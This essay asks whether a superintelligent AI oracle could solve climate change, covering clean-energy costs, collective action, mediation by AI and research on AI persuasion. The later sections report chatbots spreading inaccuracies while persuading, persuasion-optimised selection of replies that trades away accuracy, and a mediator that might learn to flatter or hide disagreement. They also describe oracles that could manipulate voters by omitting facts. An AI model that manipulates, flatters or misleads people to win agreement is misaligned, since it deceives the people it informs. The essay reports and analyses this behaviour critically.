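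Since they wrote, AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than experts expected. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a list of famous mathematical questions, and expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining problems by the end of 2026. This progress fits Amodei's view that intelligence can achieve a great deal very quickly, but mathematics has almost none of the obstacles that he and his critics describe. Williams also suggests that the ability may not carry over to other tasks, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

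People can already begin to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Wilson's tie is consistent with that prediction, but the gap shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, so the prediction may not hold. Evidence from medicine will take longer to arrive. Amodei thought the kind of AI he described could arrive in 2026 at the earliest, so his five to ten years would end between 2031 and 2036 at the earliest. A drug that enters a seven-year programme of tests today would reach patients in 2033.

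## Does climate change lack answers, or the will to act on them?

Leaders of AI companies often name climate change among the problems that advanced AI will solve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would "eventually become commonplace", Capital Brief reports. Critics answer that people worked out how to fix the climate long ago and have mostly chosen not to, in which case an oracle would add little.

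In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman argues that human progress has long depended on intelligence and energy, and he expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With these and "good governance", he writes, people could in theory have anything else. Because this assumes good governance, someone who blames global warming on weak governments could accept the argument and still expect AI to do little about the problem.

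In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether AI could get the energy it needed without ruining climate goals. According to ITPro, he replied that the world would miss those goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. Schmidt's explanation for the expected failure, poor organisation, is also close to the critics' view. For his bet to succeed, AI would have to make people better organised or find solutions that need less organising.

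### Friedman's oracle

In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines a conversation with a superintelligent oracle. In 2035, after spending $15 trillion to build the oracle, people ask it how humanity can live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to stop emitting greenhouse gases. When they ask how, the oracle replies that it is "simply reading your own research back to you" and that they have had the plan since the early 2020s.

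The plan costs more than $6 trillion a year, so the money spent on the oracle would have paid for less than two and a half years of it. The oracle adds that the job has become harder because people burned more fossil fuel to run its data centres, took on hidden debts to pay for them, and lost a decade. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem" that technology companies mistake for an information problem.

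The dialogue is persuasive partly because the people in it never ask for, for example, a cement that releases no carbon dioxide and costs less than ordinary cement. Friedman would reply that even fusion power could come too late, because warming may by then have passed tipping points beyond which it sustains itself. His own remedies are a broad carbon tax and a modern electricity grid, and he admits that American politics makes both difficult. A carbon tax delayed until 2035 could come too late for the same reason as fusion.

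### Old boilers and new wind farms

James Temple (2024), replying to Altman in *MIT Technology Review*, argues that nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries could already clean up the power sector. Yet the United States still got 60% of its electricity from fossil fuels. People have spent trillions of dollars on power stations, steel mills, boilers and cars that burn fuel, and few owners will scrap a machine that still works. New laws and wind farms also cost some people money or spoil their views, and better algorithms don't settle those conflicts.

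Samuel Dotson, an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026). Dotson blames delay on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will, not a lack of technical analysis. Changing policy requires building coalitions and winning public support. An AI's plan would also have to trade off cost against reliability and fairness, and Dotson fears that officials would hide behind its apparent authority and dismiss public objections.

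A draft philosophy chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, asks whether an AI could find a good enough solution soon enough. The solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone affected, and be affordable in the time available. Such a solution might not exist. If it does, an AI of unlimited ability might find it, but nobody knows how to build such an AI, and its calculations could take too long to help. The chapter treats intelligence as many separate abilities, so a more modest AI might lack the one the problem requires.

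Part of that case rests on the weaknesses of AI systems up to 2024, and AI systems have improved enormously since then. The chapter's point about separate abilities holds up better, because proving the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence that a system can persuade a country to close its coal mines. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee that a cheap and widely acceptable solution exists. Whether one exists depends partly on technology, and there is some evidence on how much of that technology people already have.

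### How much can existing technology do?

Emissions are not falling as fast as governments say they want. IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) gives the main figures from the latest Emissions Gap Report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Warming will soon exceed 1.5°C. To bring it back to that level by 2100, the world would have to emit 45% less in 2035 than in 2025. If every country kept its current promises, emissions would fall by only 11–15%. Present policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, and keeping all the promises would lower that only to 2.6°C.

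The report's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

These figures show that countries are doing too little, but not why. A government may hold back because its voters don't care about the climate, or because the clean alternative costs too much.

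The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a plan for reaching net zero emissions by 2050, when people would remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. In the 2023 version, the *Net Zero Roadmap*, emerging technologies such as hydrogen fuel cells for heavy vehicles supply 35% of the reductions, according to a news report on techyes. The other 65% would come from technologies that people can already buy. In the 2021 version, emerging technologies supplied almost half of the reductions.

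A more recent figure appears to support the critics even more strongly, but it doesn't show how much of the technology is ready. Hauber (2026), in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage*, reports that renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency provide over 82% of the reductions in the IEA's 2025 plan. "Electrification" covers electric cars, which are already on sale, as well as industrial processes that few factories have tried.

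The missing technology is mostly in heavy industry and long-distance transport. Temple himself says that making fertiliser and flying planes cleanly and affordably are still unsolved problems. The IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* describes the market for materials made with near-zero emissions, such as steel, as almost non-existent. It gives three reasons: competitive technology is scarce, policy support is weak and customers won't pay extra. An oracle might help with the technology, which could lower the price and make the other two problems matter less.

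In electricity, the technology is much further along. Companies and governments installed a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*. But clean power stations reduce emissions only if they replace dirty ones, and renewables and nuclear power met only about 60% of that year's roughly 3% rise in electricity demand. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy still rose slightly.

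The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) calls the transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge", but it also says that clean technologies are spreading because they increasingly make economic sense. Cost depends heavily on technology, so speed and technology are harder to separate than the first claim suggests.

### How a cheaper answer reduces the will required

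The best reply to Friedman is that new knowledge can reduce the amount of willpower a problem demands. A carbon price, which charges polluters for each tonne they emit, gives a rough way to measure this. To make clean power competitive with gas power, a government needs a carbon price of at least:

(cost of clean power − cost of gas power) / emissions from gas power

Suppose clean power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour than gas power, and gas power emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The government then needs a carbon price of 40/0.4, or $100 a tonne, to make gas power cost as much as clean power. If research cuts the difference to $10, a carbon price of $25 a tonne is enough. For a household that uses four megawatt-hours a year, the extra cost of clean power falls from $160 to $40.

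More governments can win a vote on a carbon price of $25 a tonne than on one of $100. Singapore, which Friedman recommends as a model, charges 45 Singapore dollars a tonne in 2026, or about 35 US dollars, which would close a $25 gap but not a $100 one. If clean power became cheaper than gas power, governments wouldn't need a carbon price, and people who had never worried about the climate would switch to save money.

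The same calculation applies to Temple's point about machines that still work. Suppose power from a new gas plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $35 is for fuel and running costs. A company choosing what to build compares clean power with the full $60, but a company that already owns a gas plant compares it with $35, because it has already paid for construction.

| Cost of clean power per megawatt-hour | Carbon price needed to beat a new gas plant | Carbon price needed to replace an existing one |
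|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 a tonne | $162.50 a tonne |
| $70 | $25 a tonne | $87.50 a tonne |
| $35 | None | None |

Cheaper technology helps in both cases, but companies building new plants will choose it long before owners of old plants decide to close them. The cost of clean power also has to include batteries or backup for when there is little sun or wind. Even if the power is cheap, neighbours may still object to a power line.

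The cost gap can also close when fossil fuels become more expensive. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* describes the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil and gas, as the largest energy shock in history. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the agency thinks the shock is "turbocharging" electrification. Expensive fuel affects buyers much as a carbon price does, but it doesn't need political approval.

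Some climate measures would need public money however cheap they became. Solar panels spread because their owners can use or sell the electricity, but removing carbon dioxide from the air and burying it earns nothing unless somebody pays for the service. UNEP's route back to 1.5°C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, which would cost $32 trillion at $100 a tonne. If an oracle found a way to do it for $30 a tonne, it would save over $22 trillion. Countries would still have to share a bill of nearly $10 trillion for something that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing.

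### Who made solar power cheap?

Falling costs can greatly change the politics of climate action, as solar power shows. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at about $460 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and $44 in 2023. To compete with gas power at $60, leaving aside the cost of storage, solar would have needed a carbon price of $1,000 a tonne in 2010, far more than any country has charged, but none in 2023.

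This supports Altman's side of the argument, but government policy was responsible for much of the progress. From 2000, a German law made grid companies buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The price was initially about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what ordinary electricity cost to generate, and customers paid the difference through their bills. The guaranteed demand encouraged manufacturers, increasingly in China and often with state support, to build much bigger factories.

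In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. These policies worked partly by giving companies a reason to do their own research. Research was the most important cause over the whole period, but after 2001 the savings from larger factories became nearly as important.

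An oracle could have shortened solar research. If someone in 1980 had asked it for the best way to make a solar cell, it might have described the thinner wafers and more efficient cells that engineers took decades to develop. But somebody would still have had to build the factories and find customers for the first expensive panels. Panel prices have fallen by about 20% each time total production doubled. At that rate, a fall of almost 90% takes ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold increase in total production.

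So political will produced some of the knowledge that later made it less necessary. IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding rapidly* (2026) describes the same change across clean technology, where policy led the market at first and cost increasingly drives it now. The ozone layer, which Dotson cites as proof of what cooperation can do, also fits this pattern. Governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying it, which became much easier once chemical companies could make affordable substitutes.

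### How much electricity does AI use?

AI's contribution to climate change so far comes mainly from the electricity its data centres use. The IEA estimated in April 2025 that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That forecast depends on how quickly companies can build data centres, connect them to the grid and improve their chips.

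Dotson cites a high-case projection from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which American data centres would use 600 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, nearly 13% of the country's electricity and more than Texas used in 2024. If gas plants supplied all of it at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit 240 million tonnes a year. That is about 0.4% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions, although the plants would be a serious burden on the places that host them.

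AI's electricity use seems much smaller when judged by chat queries. Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query takes about 0.34 watt-hours, according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT's Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence*. At that rate, a billion queries a day would use only about 0.12 terawatt-hours a year. But because the figure is an average for chat, it is little help in estimating the energy needed to train models or run agents that work for hours. A superintelligent oracle might also need far more computing to answer one hard question.

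Estimates of the emissions AI could prevent are larger and much less certain. The IEA calculated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running factories more efficiently and fitting more renewable power onto the grid, could prevent about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year by 2035. The agency warned that nothing under way at the time would ensure this, and that the actual reduction could be marginal.

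Nicholas Stern and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and road transport alone. Their figure is higher partly because they assume AI will speed up the adoption of products such as meat substitutes and electric cars. That requires people to change what they buy, which the critics doubt AI can bring about.

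A 45% cut from 2025 levels is about 26 billion tonnes a year. The reductions the IEA estimates would supply about 5% of that cut, and those at the top of Stern's range about 20%. Neither estimate tests Altman's promise directly, because they cover foreseeable uses of AI and leave out inventions nobody has thought of yet.

Dotson objects that the AI programs useful for climate work are specialised and use only a small fraction of the electricity that new data centres demand, so their benefits can't justify building data centres for chatbots. The distinction between specialised programs and chatbots has become less clear now that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design proteins, but most people still don't use chatbots to study batteries.

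These figures make Schmidt's bet look better than his critics allow. If American data centres added 240 million tonnes a year, AI would need to cut emissions elsewhere by only 0.4% to offset this. But the bet doesn't require giving up climate goals. Modelling by the Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that gas would meet most of the new demand from data centres under current American policies, but that clean power could meet most of it under better ones. Companies could then build the AI with far less harm to the climate.

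### Should the world wait for better answers?

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so long-term warming depends on the total that people emit. That is a problem for anyone who would go further than Schmidt and postpone expensive cuts until AI makes them cheap. According to UNEP, every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. Removing those 200 billion tonnes later would cost $20 trillion at $100 a tonne, a price well below today's for capturing carbon dioxide from the air with machines. Removal also wouldn't bring back whatever the extra warming had destroyed.

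Dotson compares two scenarios for the United States, one in which emissions start falling rapidly now and reach zero in 2050, and one in which a breakthrough allows dramatic cuts later. The second produces more than four times the emissions of the first. He calls the scenarios stylised, and the ratio depends on how long the delay lasts and how fast emissions fall afterwards.

The longer the world waits for a breakthrough, the faster it must then cut emissions to stay within the same total. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 25 years, the total equals 12.5 years of emissions at today's rate. If the world instead continues at today's rate for five years, it must then reach zero within 15 years to keep to that total. If it waits ten years, it has five years left to reach zero. After more than 12.5 years, it will already have exceeded the total, however good the oracle's answer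 is.

Replacing the world's power stations, furnaces and vehicles in five years would be very hard, even with perfect designs. In *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis*, Heiman (2026) imagines suddenly receiving the recipe for a hyper-efficient nuclear reactor. People would still need decades to build the plants and train the staff. AI that could also run factories and construction sites might shorten this, but it would be much more powerful and less contained than an oracle.

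Waiting would also slow the progress it depends on. If Germany had refused to buy solar panels until they were cheap, manufacturers would have had much less reason to build the factories that made them cheap. An oracle could replace some of the experience manufacturers gained this way, but nobody knows how much, or when such an oracle will exist. A country that starts cutting emissions now can still use an oracle's answers if one arrives early, but a country that waits will face a bigger problem if none arrives.

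Waiting is easier to justify in the few areas where existing methods are very expensive and research is moving quickly. A government with a billion dollars for carbon removal could bury two million tonnes at $500 a tonne. If it spent the money on research that halved the price, it would bury nothing at first, but every later billion would remove four million tonnes. How it should weigh those later gains against damage today depends partly on how much it values the future. The same reasoning doesn't justify delaying a wind farm that is already cheaper than the gas plant it would replace.

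## Can better advice produce agreement and action?

Cheaper technology can reduce the sacrifice needed to solve a problem, but people may refuse even a small sacrifice that would leave them all better off if everyone made it. Economists study this with the public goods game. Ten players start with $10 each and privately decide whether to put the money into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and shares it equally among all ten, including anyone who kept their $10.

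| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Everyone else ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 | – |
| 9 | $27 | $37 |
| 4 | $12 | $22 |
| 1 | $3 | $13 |
| 0 | – | $10 |

If everyone contributes, each player ends with $30. If one player keeps the money while the other nine contribute, that player ends with $37. Each dollar in the pot returns only 30 cents to the person who gave it, so a player is $7 better off keeping the $10, whatever the others do. But if all ten follow this reasoning, they finish with $10 each. In a collective action problem like this one, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each gains more by leaving the cost to others.

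Players who understand all this still face the same temptation. If one asked an oracle how to end up with the most money, the correct answer would be to keep the $10.

Real people are less selfish than the calculation assumes. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half the players in such a game would give more if the others gave more, while about 30% gave nothing no matter what the others did. When people play repeatedly, those who match others' giving tend to notice the players who give nothing and cut back, so contributions usually fall.

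### Changing the rules of the game

An oracle could still help by suggesting better rules, such as an agreement that nobody pays unless all ten players sign. Refusing would no longer bring in $37, because it would cancel the agreement and leave everyone with $10. Even a selfish player would then want to sign. But one stubborn player could block the agreement or demand a bribe for signing.

If the agreement instead takes effect with four signatures, it is much harder to block. The four signers end with $12 each, which is better than $10, but everyone would rather be one of the six outsiders, who end with $22 each. To choose the threshold for a real treaty, negotiators have to predict which countries would sign each version, and an oracle might do this much better than diplomats.

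Better monitoring would help as well. A player who breaks the agreement gains $7, so the expected fine has to be larger than that. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the fine must exceed $14, but if they catch all of them, anything over $7 is enough. An oracle that could work out each country's emissions from satellite images and trade records would therefore make milder penalties effective.

It could also raise the return on contributing. If the pot grew elevenfold, each dollar would return $1.10 to the giver, and even a selfish player would contribute. Cheap solar power has had a similar effect on climate policy.

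But an oracle can't give anyone the authority to collect a fine. In an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, players could pay to punish one another after each round, and contributions rose instead of falling. A government can punish people within its country, but countries have no government above them. They can refuse to sign a treaty or leave it later, as the United States did when it twice withdrew from the Paris climate agreement.

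### The ozone layer and smallpox

Countries can sometimes enforce a treaty themselves. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it in 1990 to phase CFCs out completely. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

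The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which discouraged free-riding. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change. The case was unusually favourable because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes once they expected regulation to create a market for them. American officials also calculated that the United States, the largest player, would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had little reason to free-ride.

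Smallpox took much longer. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not certify that the disease was gone until 1980. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

Part of the delay came from missing knowledge. Early vaccines spoiled in the heat, and manufacturers could not mass-produce a reliable freeze-dried version until the 1950s. In the late 1960s, health workers in West Africa found that they could stop outbreaks by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them, rather than nearly everyone. An oracle could have suggested both ideas much earlier.

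The rest of the delay is harder to blame on ignorance. A suitable vaccine existed when the World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, but governments gave the programme little money until 1967, when smallpox was still infecting at least ten million people a year. The better-funded campaign cost about $300 million and had support from both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

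### What governments do with evidence

The effect of knowledge is hard to isolate in these histories because technology, money and politics were changing at the same time. Economists have measured that effect more directly in local government.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. The researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and estimated that attending had raised the chance of using such reminders by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used them.

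That is a large effect for 45 minutes, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, but the researchers found no clear sign that any type of mayor or town was more likely to act on the evidence. Mayors who could not stand for re-election responded about as much as those who could. The experiment can't show whether the research itself persuaded the mayors, since a simple recommendation to send letters might have worked just as well.

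American cities made much less use of evidence from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a letter, email or other message, such as a request to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped design the messages, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Even so, the cities later used the tested version in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

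| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The message had no benefit or did worse | 25% |
| The benefit was not statistically significant | 25% |
| The benefit was statistically significant | 30% |
| The city staff who ran the trial had left | 19% |
| At least one of them was still there | 33% |
| The city had not sent such a message before | 12% |
| The trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% |

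The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Adoption rose with the size of the benefit, from 17% in the lowest third of trials to 38% in the highest, but this could have been chance. The most important factor was whether the city already sent a message of that kind. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, when researchers and others who tried to predict the results had expected 11. Cities dropped almost all the new messages, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 points.

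DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of a letter is easy when somebody already has the job of sending it, but a new letter needs a new routine. Of the 15 staff members who mentioned their trial's result, 14 remembered it correctly, so forgetting was not the main problem. When asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees ranked having their leaders make it a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities gained only about a third of the improvement that keeping every successful message would have brought.

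The two studies are compatible. Many of the Brazilian mayors may have lacked the information, whereas the American cities had it but lacked a routine for using it. An oracle with access to the second study could give more useful advice, such as changing a letter that a city already sends. But both studies concern cheap messages that hardly anyone opposes. A policy that redistributes money has to overcome opposition from the people who would lose money, as well as inertia.

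### Can AI help people agree?

When people disagree about what to do, they might use an AI as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

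1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The group votes on the leading drafts and privately criticises the winner. The machine then writes revised versions, and the group votes again.

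In 75 of the groups, a randomly chosen participant also acted as mediator. These mediators received training and were promised a bonus for writing the statement people liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over non-professionals, though the machine took only seconds.

The discussions also brought people's views closer together. The majority's lead over the minority in a group grew by about eight percentage points, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had switched to the majority side. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

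Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may agree on an inaccurate statement.

The participants also gave up nothing by agreeing. Ten players of the public goods game could all endorse the statement "we should all contribute" and each still have $7 to gain by keeping their money. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, suggests more speculatively that AI could help countries negotiate the text of an agreement. The same method could search thousands of draft treaties for one that every government would sign. However, negotiators have a reason to misstate what they would accept, and the essay lists such strategic behaviour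 among the unsolved problems.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants any reading or writing, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who never took part might feel less bound by the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a machine built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, in which people are supposed to reach their own conclusions. In reply to a similar worry, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

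An AI can also improve a political argument without trying to settle it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online argument an assistant that suggested how to word their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

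### How persuasive is AI?

An oracle could try to create political will more directly, by changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after.

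The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point.

The models' claims were accurate 81% of the time overall, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other strategies. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

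Falsehoods don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible seems to run short of true ones.

A second set of experiments, by Lin and colleagues, found that chatbots could also move voters in three countries towards a candidate they had opposed. According to Nature Asia (2025), the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when they were explicitly told to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the facts were less reliable when the chatbots argued for right-wing positions. Telling a model to be honest is therefore a weak safeguard when its task is to win an argument.

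In text conversations, AI is now more persuasive than expert human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

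Much of the AI's advantage came from the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Readers were poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

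But the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A climate policy needs support for decades, so a government relying on persuasion would have to keep persuading people.

Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, the least of the eight methods tested. The most effective method raised it by 23.7 points. It combined information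 with techniques such as stirring emotions, asking for small commitments first and getting people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing.

Signing a petition is easy, and the participants were paid to take part. Still, the results suggest that an oracle that only gave information would lose only about a third of the effect. They also suggest why someone who wanted action might let the oracle do more than inform.

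### When does informing become persuading?

Suppose a city council asks an oracle to help it win a referendum on charging drivers. If the oracle chooses its words to gain the most votes, it is acting as an agent and using voters as a means.

Hackenburg and colleagues built a simple version of this in 2025. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, had a chatbot generate at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This method made chatbots built on openly available models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Consequence-invariant training, the basis of Scientist AI, forbids rewarding a predictor for the effects its answers have on people. Training an oracle to be good at supplying political will would therefore remove one of the main reasons to trust it.

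Even an oracle that made only true statements could win the referendum by leaving out what the charge would cost people who drive to night shifts.

But changing somebody's mind is not always manipulation. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking hopes that the patient will quit, and most people would call that good advice. An oracle could likewise give the best case for and against the charge, say what it is uncertain about and answer questions from both sides. It would help voters decide without having a preferred result. The council could let opponents check the answer before publishing it, since they would be the first to notice if it had left out the night shifts.

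Mediation can meet the same standard if people know how it works and can reject what it proposes. The Habermas Machine mostly meets it, because participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they criticised and voted on them. But its designers trained it to win approval, so a more capable version might learn to write pleasant statements that hide a disagreement, much as a chatbot learns to flatter.

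Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them may not protect them much. The participants in Lin's experiments knew this, and the AI still persuaded them. People may be more wary of an adviser they think is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. If an oracle campaigned for the charge, opponents of the charge might therefore stop believing its traffic forecasts.

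Information alone can sometimes make people willing to act. In a survey of 125 countries published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues found that 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but people thought only 43% of others in their country would. Many players in the public goods game give more when they expect others to, so correcting this underestimate could raise contributions without any persuasive language.

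Even this is not entirely neutral. "Most people will contribute" and "few people will contribute" could each come true because the oracle announced it, as a forecast of a bank run can, so somebody would have to decide which one it should announce.

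## What is left for people to decide, and who asks the questions?

Even if an oracle could predict exactly what every climate policy would cost and how much damage it would prevent, people would still have to decide how much to spend. Most of the costs fall on people alive now, while most of the benefits go to people not yet born, so the decision depends on how to weigh one group's losses against the other's gains.

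Economists usually build this judgment into a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that people wait for it. Suppose a policy would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of r, that is worth this much today:

$1 trillion / (1 + r)^100

The result is about $249 billion at 1.4%, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government. It is about $5 billion at 5.5%, which an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives as the economist William Nordhaus's baseline in 2007. Even if everyone agrees about the damage, a policy that costs $100 billion is well worth it at the first rate and far too expensive at the second.

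### Facts and values in one percentage

Economists often calculate the rate with a formula based on the work of the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and δ (delta) is "pure time preference", which is how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year later that they live. The term η (eta) determines how much less an extra dollar counts if it goes to someone richer. If consumption grows by 1.3% a year, people in 100 years will be about 3.6 times as rich as people today. An extra dollar for them counts as much as 27 cents for people today if η is 1, but only about 8 cents if η is 2.

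*Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman, 2007) gives Stern's values as 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth. One way to reach 5.5% is to use 1.5%, 2 and 2% instead. The table starts with Stern's values and changes the growth forecast separately from δ and η.

| Growth | δ and η | Discount rate | Value today of preventing $1 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.1% and 1 | 1.4% | $249 billion |
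| 2% | 0.1% and 1 | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| 1.3% | 1.5% and 2 | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| 2% | 1.5% and 2 | 5.5% | $5 billion |

A different growth forecast halves Stern's figure, while different values for δ and η divide it by about 14. An oracle could in principle forecast growth. It could also improve on Stern's δ of 0.1%, because that is a guess at the yearly chance that humanity will be wiped out.

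Even η is partly factual. The philosopher John Broome points out in Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* that a second bathroom improves a life much less than the first. But whether the same improvement should count for more in a poor person's life than in a rich person's is a moral question, and so is whether a death matters less because it happens in 2126.

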